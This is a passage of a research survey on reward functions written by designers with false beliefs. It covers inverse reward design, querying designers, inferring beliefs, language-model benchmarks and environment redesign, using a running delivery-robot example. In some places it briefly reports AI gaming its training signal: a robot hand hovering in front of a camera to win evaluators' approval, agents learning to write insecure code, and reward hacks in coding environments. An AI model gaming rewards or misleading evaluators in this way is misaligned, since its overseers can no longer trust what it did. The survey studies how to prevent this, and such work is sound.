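A single proxy shows only what the designer considers best in M. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gets more information by asking the designer to choose from small sets of rewards. In its example, Alice wants an agent to book flights. She adjusts the reward until the agent picks a $7 nonstop flight from the training list, and doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. The agent then offers her two rewards that she would never have written. It would pick a $6 flight under the first and an $8 daytime flight under the second. She prefers the second, so the agent learns that she would pay to avoid flying overnight.

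Comparing four rewards in pairs can reveal any of 24 rankings, while choosing among all four at once has only four possible answers. In simulations with 20 questions each, Mindermann and colleagues found that small sets, even ones picked at random, led to better decisions in new environments than the original method after as few as five questions, although large sets did better at first. Choosing the most informative sets improved the results further. When the true reward contained interactions between features but the agent assumed there were none, the agent ended up with little uncertainty and still made poor decisions.

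These questions would not have helped with the delivery robot. In the designer's model of the building, every reward sends the robot down the corridor, so choosing between rewards can't reveal the laboratory penalty. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't learn the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, and they suggest designing new environments to address this.

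Using several environments may also make rewards easier to write. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) let designers write a separate reward for each environment. The agent treats each reward as evidence about a common true reward and multiplies the probabilities. The team compared this with the usual practice of tuning one reward for all environments, in one study with 30 people and a grid world and another with 60 people and a simulated robot arm. On average, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time and, in environments the designers had not seen, led to 69.8% less regret (the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour). Participants also found it much easier.

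Follow-up studies in the grid world found smaller gains, of 25.7% in time and 43.6% in regret. The method did best when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. It did about as well as the usual practice when each contained only two types or all five. Easy environments were quicker to write for but less informative, because many different rewards produced the right behaviour in them.

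The participants all saw the path they were supposed to produce and could check what each reward did, so the studies measured how hard it is to tune numbers, not the effect of a designer's false beliefs. Still, the method could help with a belief error if the designer is right about at least one environment. Suppose the delivery designer also writes a reward for a second building, where they know the laboratory door opens, and includes a penalty large enough to keep the robot out. By the same calculation as before, the mean penalty rises to 7.8, and the laboratory in the first building is worth only 0.2. The robot still has to know that the designer thought the first door was locked, or it will treat the missing penalty there as evidence too.

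Two rewards can also contradict each other. In an example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, Alice says she wants avocado toast but usually eats cake, so a method that learns from her words and one that learns from her actions would confidently infer different rewards. Multiplying their probabilities would make every candidate reward look very unlikely, and rescaling such small numbers can give a meaningless result. Their method, multitask inverse reward design, instead spreads the probability over rewards whose behaviour lies between those of the two original rewards. In a small test environment, it struck a good balance between caution and usefulness. But the method depends on disagreement to alert the agent. Two designers who both think the door is locked will both omit the penalty, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues concede that agreement on a bad behaviour is a problem for any method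 that relies on agreement.

A more recent method does not require knowing what the designer believed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trains an agent on the proxy, asks people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy, and corrects the proxy only where the proxy gave too much reward. Someone who saw the delivery robot cross the laboratory could object without having known beforehand that the door opened. But the agent has to find the bad behaviour during training, where people can see it.

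### Rewards the designer never considered

The agent must also make an assumption about which rewards the designer could have written. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes many kinds of human feedback as a choice from a set of options, plus a rule linking each option to behaviour. For a proxy reward, the options are the proxies the designer could have written, and the rule links each one to what an agent would do with it in the training environment. A designer's false belief about the door affects the rule, while never having thought of a laboratory penalty shortens the list of options.

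*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when the agent is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

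They divided such errors into five classes, according to how the agent's list differs from the person's and whether the person had access to the best option on either list. They then simulated people demonstrating routes through four grid worlds with lava, with 24 pairs of lists in each class. Regret here is the true reward lost compared with an agent that had the right list, so a negative figure means that the error helped:

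| Class | The agent's list | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options the person did not have | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options the person did not have | No | 0.23 |
| B3 | Does both | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the error usually made no difference to what the agent did. The figures for A1 and A2 mirror each other because swapping the two lists turns one class into the other. Leaving out options tended to make the agent overconfident, while adding options tended to make it underconfident.

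Class B3 was far worse, with regret as high as 24.7. In one case, the person could demonstrate only two poor routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. The agent's list contained that route along with several shorter ones that crossed less lava. The person's choice was the longest route on the list and crossed the most lava, so the agent inferred that the person wanted long routes and lava, the opposite of the truth.

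These lists were random, but a realistic bias also misled the agent. In another grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people tend to when they hear the word "goal". The best route avoided the lava and ended somewhere else. The agent assumed the person had considered this route and rejected it, so it learned a badly wrong reward, with a regret of 0.67.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that agents should err towards a long list, since this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. The evidence that A2 helps is thin, because the average over 24 cases is only −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Their experiments also used demonstrations, and for proxy rewards the advice can backfire. Suppose the delivery designer knows that the door opens but never thinks of adding a penalty, so their list contains only the original reward. With that list, the designer's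 choice would leave the robot's prior unchanged. If the robot adds one proxy with a penalty to the list, it becomes 78% sure that the designer doesn't mind the laboratory. If it adds ten, it becomes 96% sure, because it assumes the designer considered all ten and rejected them.

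## Reconstructing and asking about the designer's expectations

An agent that interprets a reward in light of the designer's beliefs has to find out what those beliefs are. Designers rarely write them down, so the agent can ask the designer or try to infer them from what the designer does.

### Inferring beliefs from actions

People act on their beliefs about how the world works, so their mistakes are evidence of what they believe. A driver who skids on ice may be driving well for a dry road. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* infers a person's beliefs by finding the rules of the world under which their actions would have been nearly optimal. It assumes that in state s the person picks action a with a probability proportional to e^Q(s, a), where Q is roughly the return they expect from that action. This expectation depends on the reward and on what they think the action does. Researchers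 who already know the reward can therefore estimate the belief by adjusting it until the observed actions are as probable as possible.

Suppose the delivery designer plans a route by hand in a practice task where each route scores 10 minus its number of steps. The corridor route scores 4 and the laboratory route scores 8. A designer who thought the laboratory door opened would choose the corridor only about 2% of the time, while one who thought it was locked would always choose it. If both beliefs seemed equally likely at first, then after seeing the designer choose the corridor once, we can be 98% confident that they think the door is locked.

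Suppose the designer also counts 5 points against entering the laboratory. A designer who knows that the door opens then values the laboratory route at 3 and picks the corridor 73% of the time. The same plan now raises the probability that the designer believes the door is locked only from 50% to 58%, because the designer may be avoiding the laboratory due to the penalty. The method therefore needs practice tasks with known rewards. The researchers found that learning beliefs and rewards together was usually too difficult. In their simulations, a method that tried to learn both together did better than chance but much worse than theirs.

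Even with a known reward, several beliefs can explain the same actions. If the person has done only one task, their behaviour fits the belief that every action leads straight to the goal. One remedy is to watch them do several tasks with different goals. Another is to assume that they are confused only about which action does what, so the agent could bring about anything they expect to happen next. This assumption suits the locked door, because a robot can stay where it is. It rules out the designer who thinks the robot can climb stairs, because none of the robot's actions would take it up them.

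The researchers also tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft with thrusters. The players seemed to underestimate gravity, and their play was best explained by a belief that the game ran more slowly than it did. At each key press, software used the inferred beliefs to work out where the player expected the craft to go, then fired whichever thruster would take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. The inferred beliefs were therefore useful, though nobody could check them against what the players believed.

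The method also assumes that the person plans well given their beliefs, that those beliefs don't change, and that the agent knows how the world works. In the continuous tasks, the inferred beliefs consisted of at most seven numbers. The method is harder to apply to a reward designer than to a player, because the designer may never steer the robot, and their beliefs will probably change if they watch it train.

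### Inferring what an evaluator thinks happened

Someone who trains an agent by scoring its behaviour can also misjudge what it just did. The people who judged the robot hand approved when it hovered in front of the camera because they thought it was holding the object. An agent with this information could treat their approval as a reward for grasping rather than hovering.

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) work out when such a correction is possible. They describe behaviour by its features, such as "holds the object", and assume the evaluator attaches a value R to each one. The behaviour's real worth is the sum of λR over all features, where λ measures how strongly each feature is present. The evaluator's score is the sum of εR, where ε measures how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present. If the agent knows ε and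 has enough scores, it can solve for R and apply those values to the features that were actually present.

In one of their examples, an evaluator scores four programs, one of which has a security flaw that the evaluator doesn't notice. The scores are then consistent with the evaluator assigning any value to a flaw, even a positive one, so the agent may learn to write insecure code. This changes if the evaluator also scores a fifth program and recognises it as valid but flawed. The evaluator believes that the fifth program differs from the one with the unnoticed flaw only in being flawed, so the difference between their scores is the value of a flaw. The agent can then mark down the program whose flaw the evaluator missed.

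Lang and Forré prove that the scores are sufficient if the true features of every possible behaviour can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the features the evaluator believes they saw. To meet this condition, the delivery designer has to believe at some point that they are watching the robot enter the laboratory. The clip could be a simulation, which Lang and Forré allow as a way of probing the evaluator's opinion.

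The agent needs to know which features matter to the evaluator, which behaviours have them and what the evaluator will believe about each observation. Lang and Forré concede that nobody has such a list of features. They show that a richer model can replace the true one if it can represent every combination of values and scores that the true one can, and if the scores still determine the answer. They suggest building it from the internal representations of large AI models, where other researchers have found many interpretable concepts. But a richer model may leave more possibilities open, so the agent may need more scores to narrow them down. Lang and Forré did not test the method or the proposal experimentally.

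### From a reward to a list of questions

The *Expectation Alignment* algorithm of Mechergui and Sreedharan takes the designer's model D^H as given and works backwards from the reward to what the designer may have expected. It covers two kinds of wish: states the agent must never visit, and states it must visit at some point. It also assumes that the designer expected optimal behaviour and was content with every policy that is optimal in D^H. Two conclusions follow:

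- If an optimal policy in D^H visits a state, the designer can't have wanted to forbid it. Only states that no optimal policy visits are possibly forbidden.
- If an optimal policy in D^H skips a state, the designer can't have required it. Only states that every optimal policy visits are possibly required.

Designers often reward steps they don't care about in themselves, and leave out states they think are certain or impossible. Mechergui and Sreedharan therefore reject the simpler approach of treating states with low rewards as forbidden and states with high rewards as required.

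The agent builds both lists with linear programs, which find the best value of a sum under linear constraints. For example, it tests the laboratory by looking for the policy that visits it most while still earning the highest possible return in D^H. If even that policy never goes there, the laboratory is possibly forbidden.

The agent then switches to its own model, D^R, and looks for a policy that respects both lists. Each state on the lists has a slack variable d, which measures how far the policy falls short for that state, and the agent minimises the total. If the total is zero, it can act without asking questions. Otherwise it asks whether it needs to avoid or visit states with positive slack. It treats the requirement as a fixed rule if the answer is yes and removes the state from the list if the answer is no. The agent repeats this until it finds a policy that meets the remaining requirements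 or no such policy is possible. With finitely many states the process always ends, at worst after a question about every state.

The published equations contain an error. For a possibly required state, the constraint is x(s) + d ≥ 0, where x(s) is the state's occupancy frequency. Neither x(s) nor d can be negative, so the constraint always holds, even for a robot that never leaves its starting square. The constraint for states the designer has confirmed as required has the same error. A linear program can't use "greater than zero", so the right-hand side should be a small positive threshold, such as 0.01. The paper's text describes the intended condition correctly, so the error is probably just a typo.

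### The delivery robot again

The corridor is the only route in the delivery designer's model, so the starting square, the five corridor squares and the destination are possibly required, and the laboratory is possibly forbidden. The robot finds that the corridor route meets all these conditions in its own model, and takes it without asking a question. The designer still wrongly believes the door is locked, but this no longer does any harm.

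If the designer wouldn't have minded the shortcut, this caution loses the robot four points on every delivery, and the robot never learns that the shortcut was acceptable. The final program also doesn't use the written reward, so a robot that wastes time in the corridor still passes. The robot could avoid this by using the reward to choose among the policies that pass.

Suppose builders now close the last two squares of the corridor. With γ = 0.9, frequencies scaled to add up to 1 and a threshold of 0.01, the program's solution sends the robot through the laboratory on about one run in 80, just often enough to meet the threshold at the destination. This adds only about 0.001 to the total slack. The robot asks about the three states where it falls short, and the designer replies that the two closed squares don't matter but the laboratory is off limits. The robot now can't reach the destination,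 so it asks whether it has to. The designer says yes, and after four questions the robot reports that it can't make the delivery, whereas under the original reward it would have crossed the laboratory.

If the designer had allowed the laboratory, one delivery in 80 would have counted as success, because the method only checks that the robot has some chance of arriving. Here too, the robot should use the written reward to pick the best permitted policy.

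The method also handles two cases that caused trouble for inverse reward design. The patrol robot's designer wants each room to have some chance of being visited and thinks button 2 provides it. Both rooms are therefore possibly required, and the robot uses its own model to find that button 1 gives each a chance. The robot that can't climb stairs asks questions, learns that the upper floor is essential, and reports failure instead of driving off the loading dock.

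The basic version still reconstructs the wrong expectations for a designer who knows the door opens but doubts the robot will find this out. The noisy version in Mechergui and Sreedharan's appendix covers designers who might expect any policy whose probability is above a chosen cut-off. A state is possibly forbidden if at least one of these policies avoids it, and possibly required if at least one visits it. In the undiscounted example with β = 1, the corridor route has a probability of 1.8%. With a cut-off of 1%, the laboratory is both possibly forbidden and possibly required, so the robot has to ask about it. With a cut-off of 5%, the corridor route is excluded, and the robot crosses the laboratory without asking.

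### The grid-world tests

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the basic algorithm in five kinds of grid world. In each, the agent had to reach a goal and avoid some randomly chosen squares, and the simulated designer was wrong about something, such as where the obstacles were. The table shows the average results on the largest grid of each kind. The last column is for a baseline that the paper labels inverse reward design:

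| Grid world | What the designer is wrong about | Size | Questions asked | Expectations the baseline violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | Doesn't know of a movable walkway | 11×11 | 14.25 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | The obstacles | 11×11 | 11.75 | 6.0 |
| Four Rooms | Which doors the agent may use | 12×12 | 4.44 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | Where the types of terrain are | 11×11 | 2.44 | 1.3 |
| Maze | Which paths are open | 9×9 | 7.5 | 1.42 |

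An 11×11 grid has 121 squares, so even 14.25 questions is far fewer than one per square. Each of these runs took less than four minutes on average. An earlier method of asking about side effects, minimax-regret querying, solved none of the problems within its 30-minute limit.

The comparison with inverse reward design is much weaker than it looks in the table. To save time, Mechergui and Sreedharan left out the inference that defines the method. Their baseline gives every possibly required state a high reward and every possibly forbidden state a negative one, then maximises the total, and it can't ask questions. Its violations therefore show that acting on the two lists without checking them is risky, which is a good reason to ask the designer, but they are little evidence of how well inverse reward design would have done.

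The algorithm violated no expectations, but the test's conditions guaranteed this, because the agent had an exact copy of the designer's model and got its answers from a stored list of correct ones rather than from a person. A real designer would sometimes answer wrongly. If each answer had an independent 5% chance of error, the chance of getting all 14 right would be only 49%. Nobody has tested whether people would answer 14 such questions patiently, or whether they could tell which square each one was about.

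### Choosing which question to ask

When an agent has many possible questions, the order matters. In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan use the effort in the designer's plan as a clue. Fetching a ladder to make tea is wasted effort if any leaves will do, but it makes sense if the good leaves matter. For each fact f that would be true at the end of the plan, the robot works out the cheapest plan in D^H that achieves the stated goal together with f. The closer its cost is to that of the designer's own plan, the more likely f is to be part of what they wanted:

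p(f) ∝ e^(−β|cost of the designer's plan − cost of the cheapest plan that includes f|)

In the tea example, this points to the good leaves and the use of the ladder, since both would explain the climb. The robot then has to ask about the ladder. It needed 4.2 questions on average over ten runs.

Mechergui and Sreedharan also ran the procedure on 25 standard planning problems. In 13 of them the robot asked nothing, because it could achieve every fact the designer's plan would have made true, which had to include whatever the designer wanted. The procedure saved few questions in block-stacking problems, where one run averaged 6.4 questions out of a possible 7. A planetary rover problem required the most questions, 29.3 out of 55.

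In Tulli and colleagues' method, the agent collects the bottlenecks from every model the designer might hold and treats each one as a possible unstated wish. It needs neither a plan from the designer nor an exact copy of D^H. For the tourist on the way to the art museum, the candidates are crossing the river and walking through the centre. If the guide can find a route that includes both, the guide doesn't need to ask.

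Suppose the bridge is closed, so the tourist can see the centre but can't cross the river on foot. If the guide asks about the centre first, they will still have to ask about the river, whatever the answer. If they ask about the river first, one question is enough, because a tourist who insists on crossing it can't have what they want, and one who doesn't mind can take a route through the centre. Tulli and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent asks the fewest questions by starting with the candidates it can't achieve.

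In three of the four environments that Tulli and colleagues tested on 8×8 grids, the agent asked 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 when it asked about every candidate. In the fourth, Four Rooms, it asked 3.2 either way. On 4×4 grids the agent asked 2.0 to 3.3 questions, compared with 3.7 to 4.8. The reduction on 6×6 grids varied widely, and it was not statistically significant at the usual threshold in the three environments with a published significance test. Each set-up had only three trials. Pruning the possibilities on the 8×8 grids took more than five minutes. The designers were simulated here too, and Tulli and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

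Their method looks only for things the designer wants to happen. If the last two corridor squares are closed, the delivery robot asks about them, learns that they don't matter, and then crosses the laboratory without asking, because the laboratory isn't a bottleneck in anyone's model. An agent unsure of the designer's model could combine the two approaches by treating a state as possibly forbidden if any candidate model would put it on that list.

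### Can language models do this?

The algorithms above need a formal model of the task, but a language model can work from a written description and ask questions in ordinary words. Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether its questions would be useful. They made 500 planning problems in five domains. For each problem, the language model received the real situation, the user's mistaken version of it, the plan the user expected and some of the user's goals. It had to name all the goals.

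None of the four models tested asked a question without being told to. This is weak evidence about their habits, because the prompt told them to identify the goals, not to help a user who was there to reply. In a second experiment, the prompt told three of the models to ask questions first. Another language model, which knew the true goals, played the user and answered them. The table gives the share of problems in which the two models with the fullest results named exactly the right goals:

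| Domain | Gemma, without questions | Gemma, with questions | Qwen, without questions | Qwen, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% | 42% | 19% | 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% | 18% | 24% | 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% | 32% | 39% | 31% |
| Rovers | 22% | 21% | 52% | 37% |
| Satellite | 4% | 8% | 12% | 11% |

Questions helped Gemma a great deal in Blocksworld, where the task is to stack blocks, but made little difference to it elsewhere. They made Qwen worse in four of the five domains, most of all in Rovers. Qwen still found 70% of the hidden goals there, down from 75%. But it added goals the user didn't have in 34% of its answers, up from 5%, and a single extra goal made an answer wrong.

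The simulated user is partly to blame. It often listed the goals outright, which should have made the task easy, but it also mixed false statements into otherwise correct replies. In one reply, it said the goal list in the problem file was "exhaustive", although the model's copy was missing some goals. A real user could make the same mistake by forgetting how little information the agent has.

The problems also don't quite represent belief errors. Sikes and Sreedharan removed goals at random and separately added random false facts to the user's picture of the starting situation. The false facts didn't cause the user to leave out a goal, whereas the tea drinker leaves out water because of a false belief. The *Goal Alignment* tests have the same weakness, since they also deleted part of the goal at random.

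In *BASIS*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026) study requests that result from a false belief. In their opening example, a programmer sees an error message about a missing module, concludes that the package isn't installed and asks an agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling the package does what the programmer asked without fixing the error.

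Such requests seem to be common. Ruan and colleagues examined SWE-Chat, a collection of real conversations with coding agents, and judged about 47% of the instructions to be incomplete or incorrect for the user's underlying task. The agents noticed the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. Some of these gaps reflected unstated preferences rather than false beliefs.

The benchmark has 390 requests about software, education, culture and personal preferences. The table shows scores for the proposed solutions, averaged over the four subjects:

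| Model | Asked only for a solution | Told to infer the user's beliefs first | Told to infer them, with ten turns of earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |

Prompting the models to consider the user's beliefs improved every model's average score. It also raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score above the 26.0 it got with a general instruction to reason step by step. Adding earlier conversation helped far more, although some of that gain may have come from clues about the fault itself rather than about the user's beliefs. Ruan and colleagues didn't test the conversations without the prompt, so the two effects are hard to separate.

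Every model tested scored below the baseline on average when given a different user's beliefs. An agent that is wrong about someone's beliefs may therefore do worse than one that ignores them. Similarly, the delivery robot using inverse reward design entered the laboratory because it assumed that the designer knew about the door.

Language models wrote most of the benchmark's scenarios, and the main judge, Qwen3.8-27B, was also one of the models tested. In a sample of cases, human experts agreed with 83% of its verdicts on solutions. This agreement makes the broad pattern credible, but small differences between models mean little.

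### What questions cannot reach

Asking the designer works only if the agent can represent the distinction it is asking about and the designer can recognise it. Mechergui and Sreedharan list differences in vocabulary, knowledge and reasoning as separate sources of misunderstanding. Their algorithm fails for a designer who lumps the corridor and the laboratory together as "on the way". Every optimal policy passes through that combined state, so the algorithm rules out the possibility that the designer has forbidden it. The robot then crosses the laboratory without asking, although the designer would have understood the question.

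The agent's vocabulary can also be too coarse. Suppose the designer wants the robot to stay out of the laboratory only during experiments, but the robot's map has a single state for the laboratory. The question "Do I need to avoid the laboratory?" then has no correct yes-or-no answer, because "no" would allow visits during experiments and "yes" would rule out harmless visits at other times.

A designer may also answer from the same false belief that made the reward wrong. All these methods assume that people can recognise what they want when somebody mentions it. But if the robot asks whether it needs to avoid the laboratory, the designer may say no because they think it can't get in. The algorithm then takes the laboratory off the list of possibly forbidden states, and the robot is free to use the laboratory.

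An agent that has D^H could anticipate this. It knows that the designer thinks the laboratory is out of reach, so it has more reason to doubt a "no" about that room than one about a corridor square. The published algorithms treat both answers as equally final. The agent could also include the missing fact in its question by asking whether the designer would mind it using the laboratory door, which opens when pushed. The designer can then give an informed answer and, now knowing that the door opens, can also add the missing penalty themselves.

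## Correcting the designer, changing the environment or limiting the agent

To ask about the laboratory door, an agent has to know which fact the designer is missing. Other methods show the designer how a reward behaves in new environments, score that reward, or explain the agent's plan. Others leave the designer's belief alone and instead lock the door or make the agent optimise less.

### Showing the designer a revealing environment

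*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a method that tries to expose failures in a reward earlier. Designers already write a reward for a few environments and revise it when they later come across one where it fails. The method takes the designer's current reward and a simulator that can generate many environments, and proposes the next environment for the designer to examine.

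To choose an environment, the agent treats each reward the designer writes as evidence, as in inverse reward design, and keeps a probability for every candidate true reward. It then estimates how much the designer's next reward would reduce its uncertainty in each environment, and proposes the environment with the largest reduction. Suppose the delivery robot assigns equal probability to laboratory penalties of 0, 5 and 10, which is 1.58 bits of uncertainty. As before, a building with a locked door would give it no information. With β = 1 and the same two possible rewards as before, a building where the door opens would give it about 0.65 bits. The robot would therefore propose the building where the door opens, and a designer who saw it enter the laboratory would probably add a penalty.

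The designer could do this without changing their mind about the real door. They might think the simulator had the lock wrong and still want a reward that works in both buildings. The method can therefore repair a reward without correcting the false belief that led to it.

He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that has to merge into the leftmost lane among other cars and traffic cones. With simulated designers, it led to better rewards than proposing random environments or the most crowded ones. Fourteen robotics experts then wrote rewards over four rounds. In environments held back for testing, the car broke the fewest of seven driving rules on average, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, when it used rewards the experts had written with the method. Some of the proposed scenes looked easy, including an almost empty road with two other cars where the current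 reward made the car crash. In others the car broke none of the rules, but experts still rated its behaviour as poor, for example because it narrowly missed another car. The study was small, with 36 reward designs, and the experts came from He and Dragan's own institution.

Jerry He and Anca Dragan assume an accurate model of the world, and note that their method works best when the simulator covers every situation the robot will meet. A designer who is certain that the laboratory door is locked may build a simulator in which it never opens, and then none of the buildings the method proposes will reveal anything about the laboratory. To avoid this, the simulator would have to vary facts the designer feels sure of, as well as the positions of cars and cones.

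### Scoring a reward against ranked behaviours

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is a cheaper check, because it doesn't require training an agent on each reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, ask a stakeholder to rank a set of behaviours and measure how closely the reward ranks them in the same order. If there are no ties, the score is

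(P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs that both put in the same order and Q the number they put in opposite orders. A score of 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. In the paper's example, a reward gives a car 10 for driving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A policy that crashes one time in ten averages 4, so the reward prefers it to staying parked, while a person would probably prefer to stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

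The 2025 study gave 11 practitioners pairs of rewards for the Hungry-Thirsty task and asked them to choose the one that matched an expert's preferences. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, followed this with a harder test, in which 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for the game Lunar Lander themselves:

| Study | Measure | Without the score | With the score |
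|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry-Thirsty, 2025 | Choices of the reward that trained better agents | 65% | 93% |
| Lunar Lander, 2026 | Landings on the target pad by agents trained on the final reward | 20% | 63% |

Participants in both studies also reported less mental effort with the score. The Lunar Lander result is statistically significant but fragile. Only five people worked without the score, and their average of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.20, the largest possible for five numbers between 0 and 1 with that average. One person's reward therefore succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never did, so one more successful or failed reward would have changed the average a great deal.

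The metric compares only the behaviours someone has listed. Suppose the delivery designer lists four: delivering in 6, 8 or 12 steps, and never arriving. The original reward ranks them as the designer does, so it scores 1. Adding a penalty for entering the laboratory doesn't change the score, because none of the four behaviours enters it. The designer believes the door is locked and so leaves out entering the laboratory, the one behaviour that would show the difference between the two rewards.

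Adding the laboratory route helps less than one might expect. Suppose the list has n behaviours, the designer ranks the laboratory route last, the reward ranks it first, and they agree about everything else. Then n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs are in opposite orders, and the score is

1 − 4/n

The reward scores 0.67 with 12 behaviours and 0.96 with 100, although the robot would always go through the laboratory in both cases. The metric counts every pair of behaviours equally, but an agent that maximises the reward chooses the behaviour that the reward ranks highest. A designer using the score should therefore check that behaviour separately.

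Muslimani and colleagues warn that a narrow set of behaviours can hide faults elsewhere, and they recommend using a varied set. In the 2025 study, they collected behaviours from agents partly trained on different rewards. This is better than relying on the designer's imagination, since such an agent might go through the door by chance. But a partly trained agent may never discover behaviours that a stronger one would.

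### Explaining the agent's plan

The agent can also tell the designer what they have wrong. In model reconciliation, which Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues introduced in 2017, the agent starts with its own model, the designer's model and the plan it intends to follow. It looks for the smallest set of corrections to the designer's model that would make the plan optimal in that model. The two models of the building may differ in dozens of ways, but the correction that the door opens when pushed is enough to explain the laboratory route. Once the designer knows this, they can add a penalty.

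This replaces the false belief with a true one, but like the querying methods, it requires the agent to know D^H. Its purpose is also a problem, because the agent explains why the plan makes sense without asking whether the designer objects to it. Expectation-aware planning lets an agent choose between explaining a surprising plan and following one the designer already expects. The delivery robot loses four points per delivery by following the expected plan. If it would lose fewer by giving an explanation, it will tell the designer about the door and then go through it. To repair the reward, it would have to wait for the designer's answer before going through.

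Timing matters for the same reason. Zhang's *EAGER* describes how an agent can reduce the listener's mental load by breaking a long explanation into pieces, delivering them as it works, and learning a good order for them. This approach suits a complicated plan, but the designer needs to hear about the laboratory door before the robot opens it.

### Making the belief true

If a designer wrongly believes that a door is locked, locking it makes the belief true, and the reward can stay as it is. *Reducing Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2026) automates the search for such changes. An earlier version, *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (2024), gives the example of a robot asked to water greenhouse plants that sit under heat lamps. The person asking expects it to use a watering pail and doesn't know that it can use a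 hose. The robot uses the hose and sprays the lamps, which shatter and start a fire. Moving the pail closer, covering the lamps or removing the hose would make this less likely.

The method takes the designer's model, the robot's model and a list of possible changes with their costs. It measures goal state divergence, which is the number of facts that differ between the final state the designer expects and the one the robot reaches. Several plans may achieve the same goal, so the method calculates the smallest and largest divergence over all pairs of plans and searches for the lowest-cost changes that bring both within set limits.

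In the delivery example, the parcel ends up in the right place by either route, so the divergence would miss the problem. Sikes and colleagues suggest adding facts that record what happened on the way, such as "the robot has been in the laboratory". With that fact and one for the lock, the differences are:

| Change | Smallest difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| Tell the designer that the door is unlocked | 0 | 1 |
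| Lock the door | 0 | 0 |

Telling the designer that the door is unlocked removes the disagreement about the lock. But both routes are then possible in both models, so the designer might expect the robot to take the corridor while it goes through the laboratory. Locking the door is the only change that guarantees the expected result without a new reward.

In the 2024 version's tests on five standard planning domains, the method took about 4 to 118 seconds on average to find the smallest set of changes, compared with 18 to 454 seconds for a search through all the combinations. The tests measured only speed and involved no human users. Sikes and colleagues created each designer's model by deleting five random facts from the robot's starting state, so five changes were always enough.

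The main objection is that the method may change the environment too much. Its upper limit covers every plan that works, including ones no sensible robot would choose. Moving the hose to the far end of the greenhouse makes it unattractive, but some plan still uses it, so only removing it satisfies the limit. Furniture that lengthened the laboratory route to seven steps would cut its return to 3 and keep a reward-maximising robot in the corridor, but the method would still require a lock, which might also shut out the people who work there. However, the strict limit doesn't depend on how well the robot plans, because even a more skilful planner can't find a plan that leads through the door if none exists.

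Changing the environment also helps with errors that no reward can fix. A lift would let the robot reach the upper floor, as the designer believed it could, and the parcel would arrive. For the patrol robot, rewiring the two buttons to match the designer's beliefs would solve the problem.

Builders of coding environments do something similar when they close loopholes so that a patch can pass only by fixing the bug. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* quotes Sara Price of Anthropic as calling this the main defence against reward hacks. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* reports that removing workable hacks from training environments helped, but deleting examples of hacking from the training data did not. However, the designer's belief stays true only while the repair holds, and OpenAI's patch to its agents' communication channel held for only days.

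### Rewards with a margin

The remaining methods leave the false belief in place and try to limit the damage. In *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024) consider a designer who steers an agent with a limited budget of bonuses and may be slightly wrong about how the agent responds. Suppose the delivery designer knows about the door and offers a single bonus for using the corridor. A bonus of 4 makes the two routes tie at 8, so the robot might take either. A bonus of 5 puts the corridor ahead by 1, so the robot will still choose it if it misjudges the bonus by less than 1. Wu and colleagues prove that a reward with such a margin exists whenever the designer can get the best result without spending the whole budget.

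The margin also protects against an agent that optimises imperfectly. If the odds of each route grow exponentially with its return, as in the noisy models above with β = 1, the robot takes the corridor 73% of the time with a bonus of 5 and 99.8% of the time with a bonus of 10. For the general case, Wu and colleagues prove that the designer loses at most this share of the best possible result:

2τ ln|A| / (b(1 − γ))

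Here τ measures how noisy the agent's choices are, |A| is the number of actions, and b is the lead of the best policy over the next best. The bound is loose, since it still allows a loss of 28% with four actions, γ = 0.9, b = 1 and very little noise (τ = 0.01).

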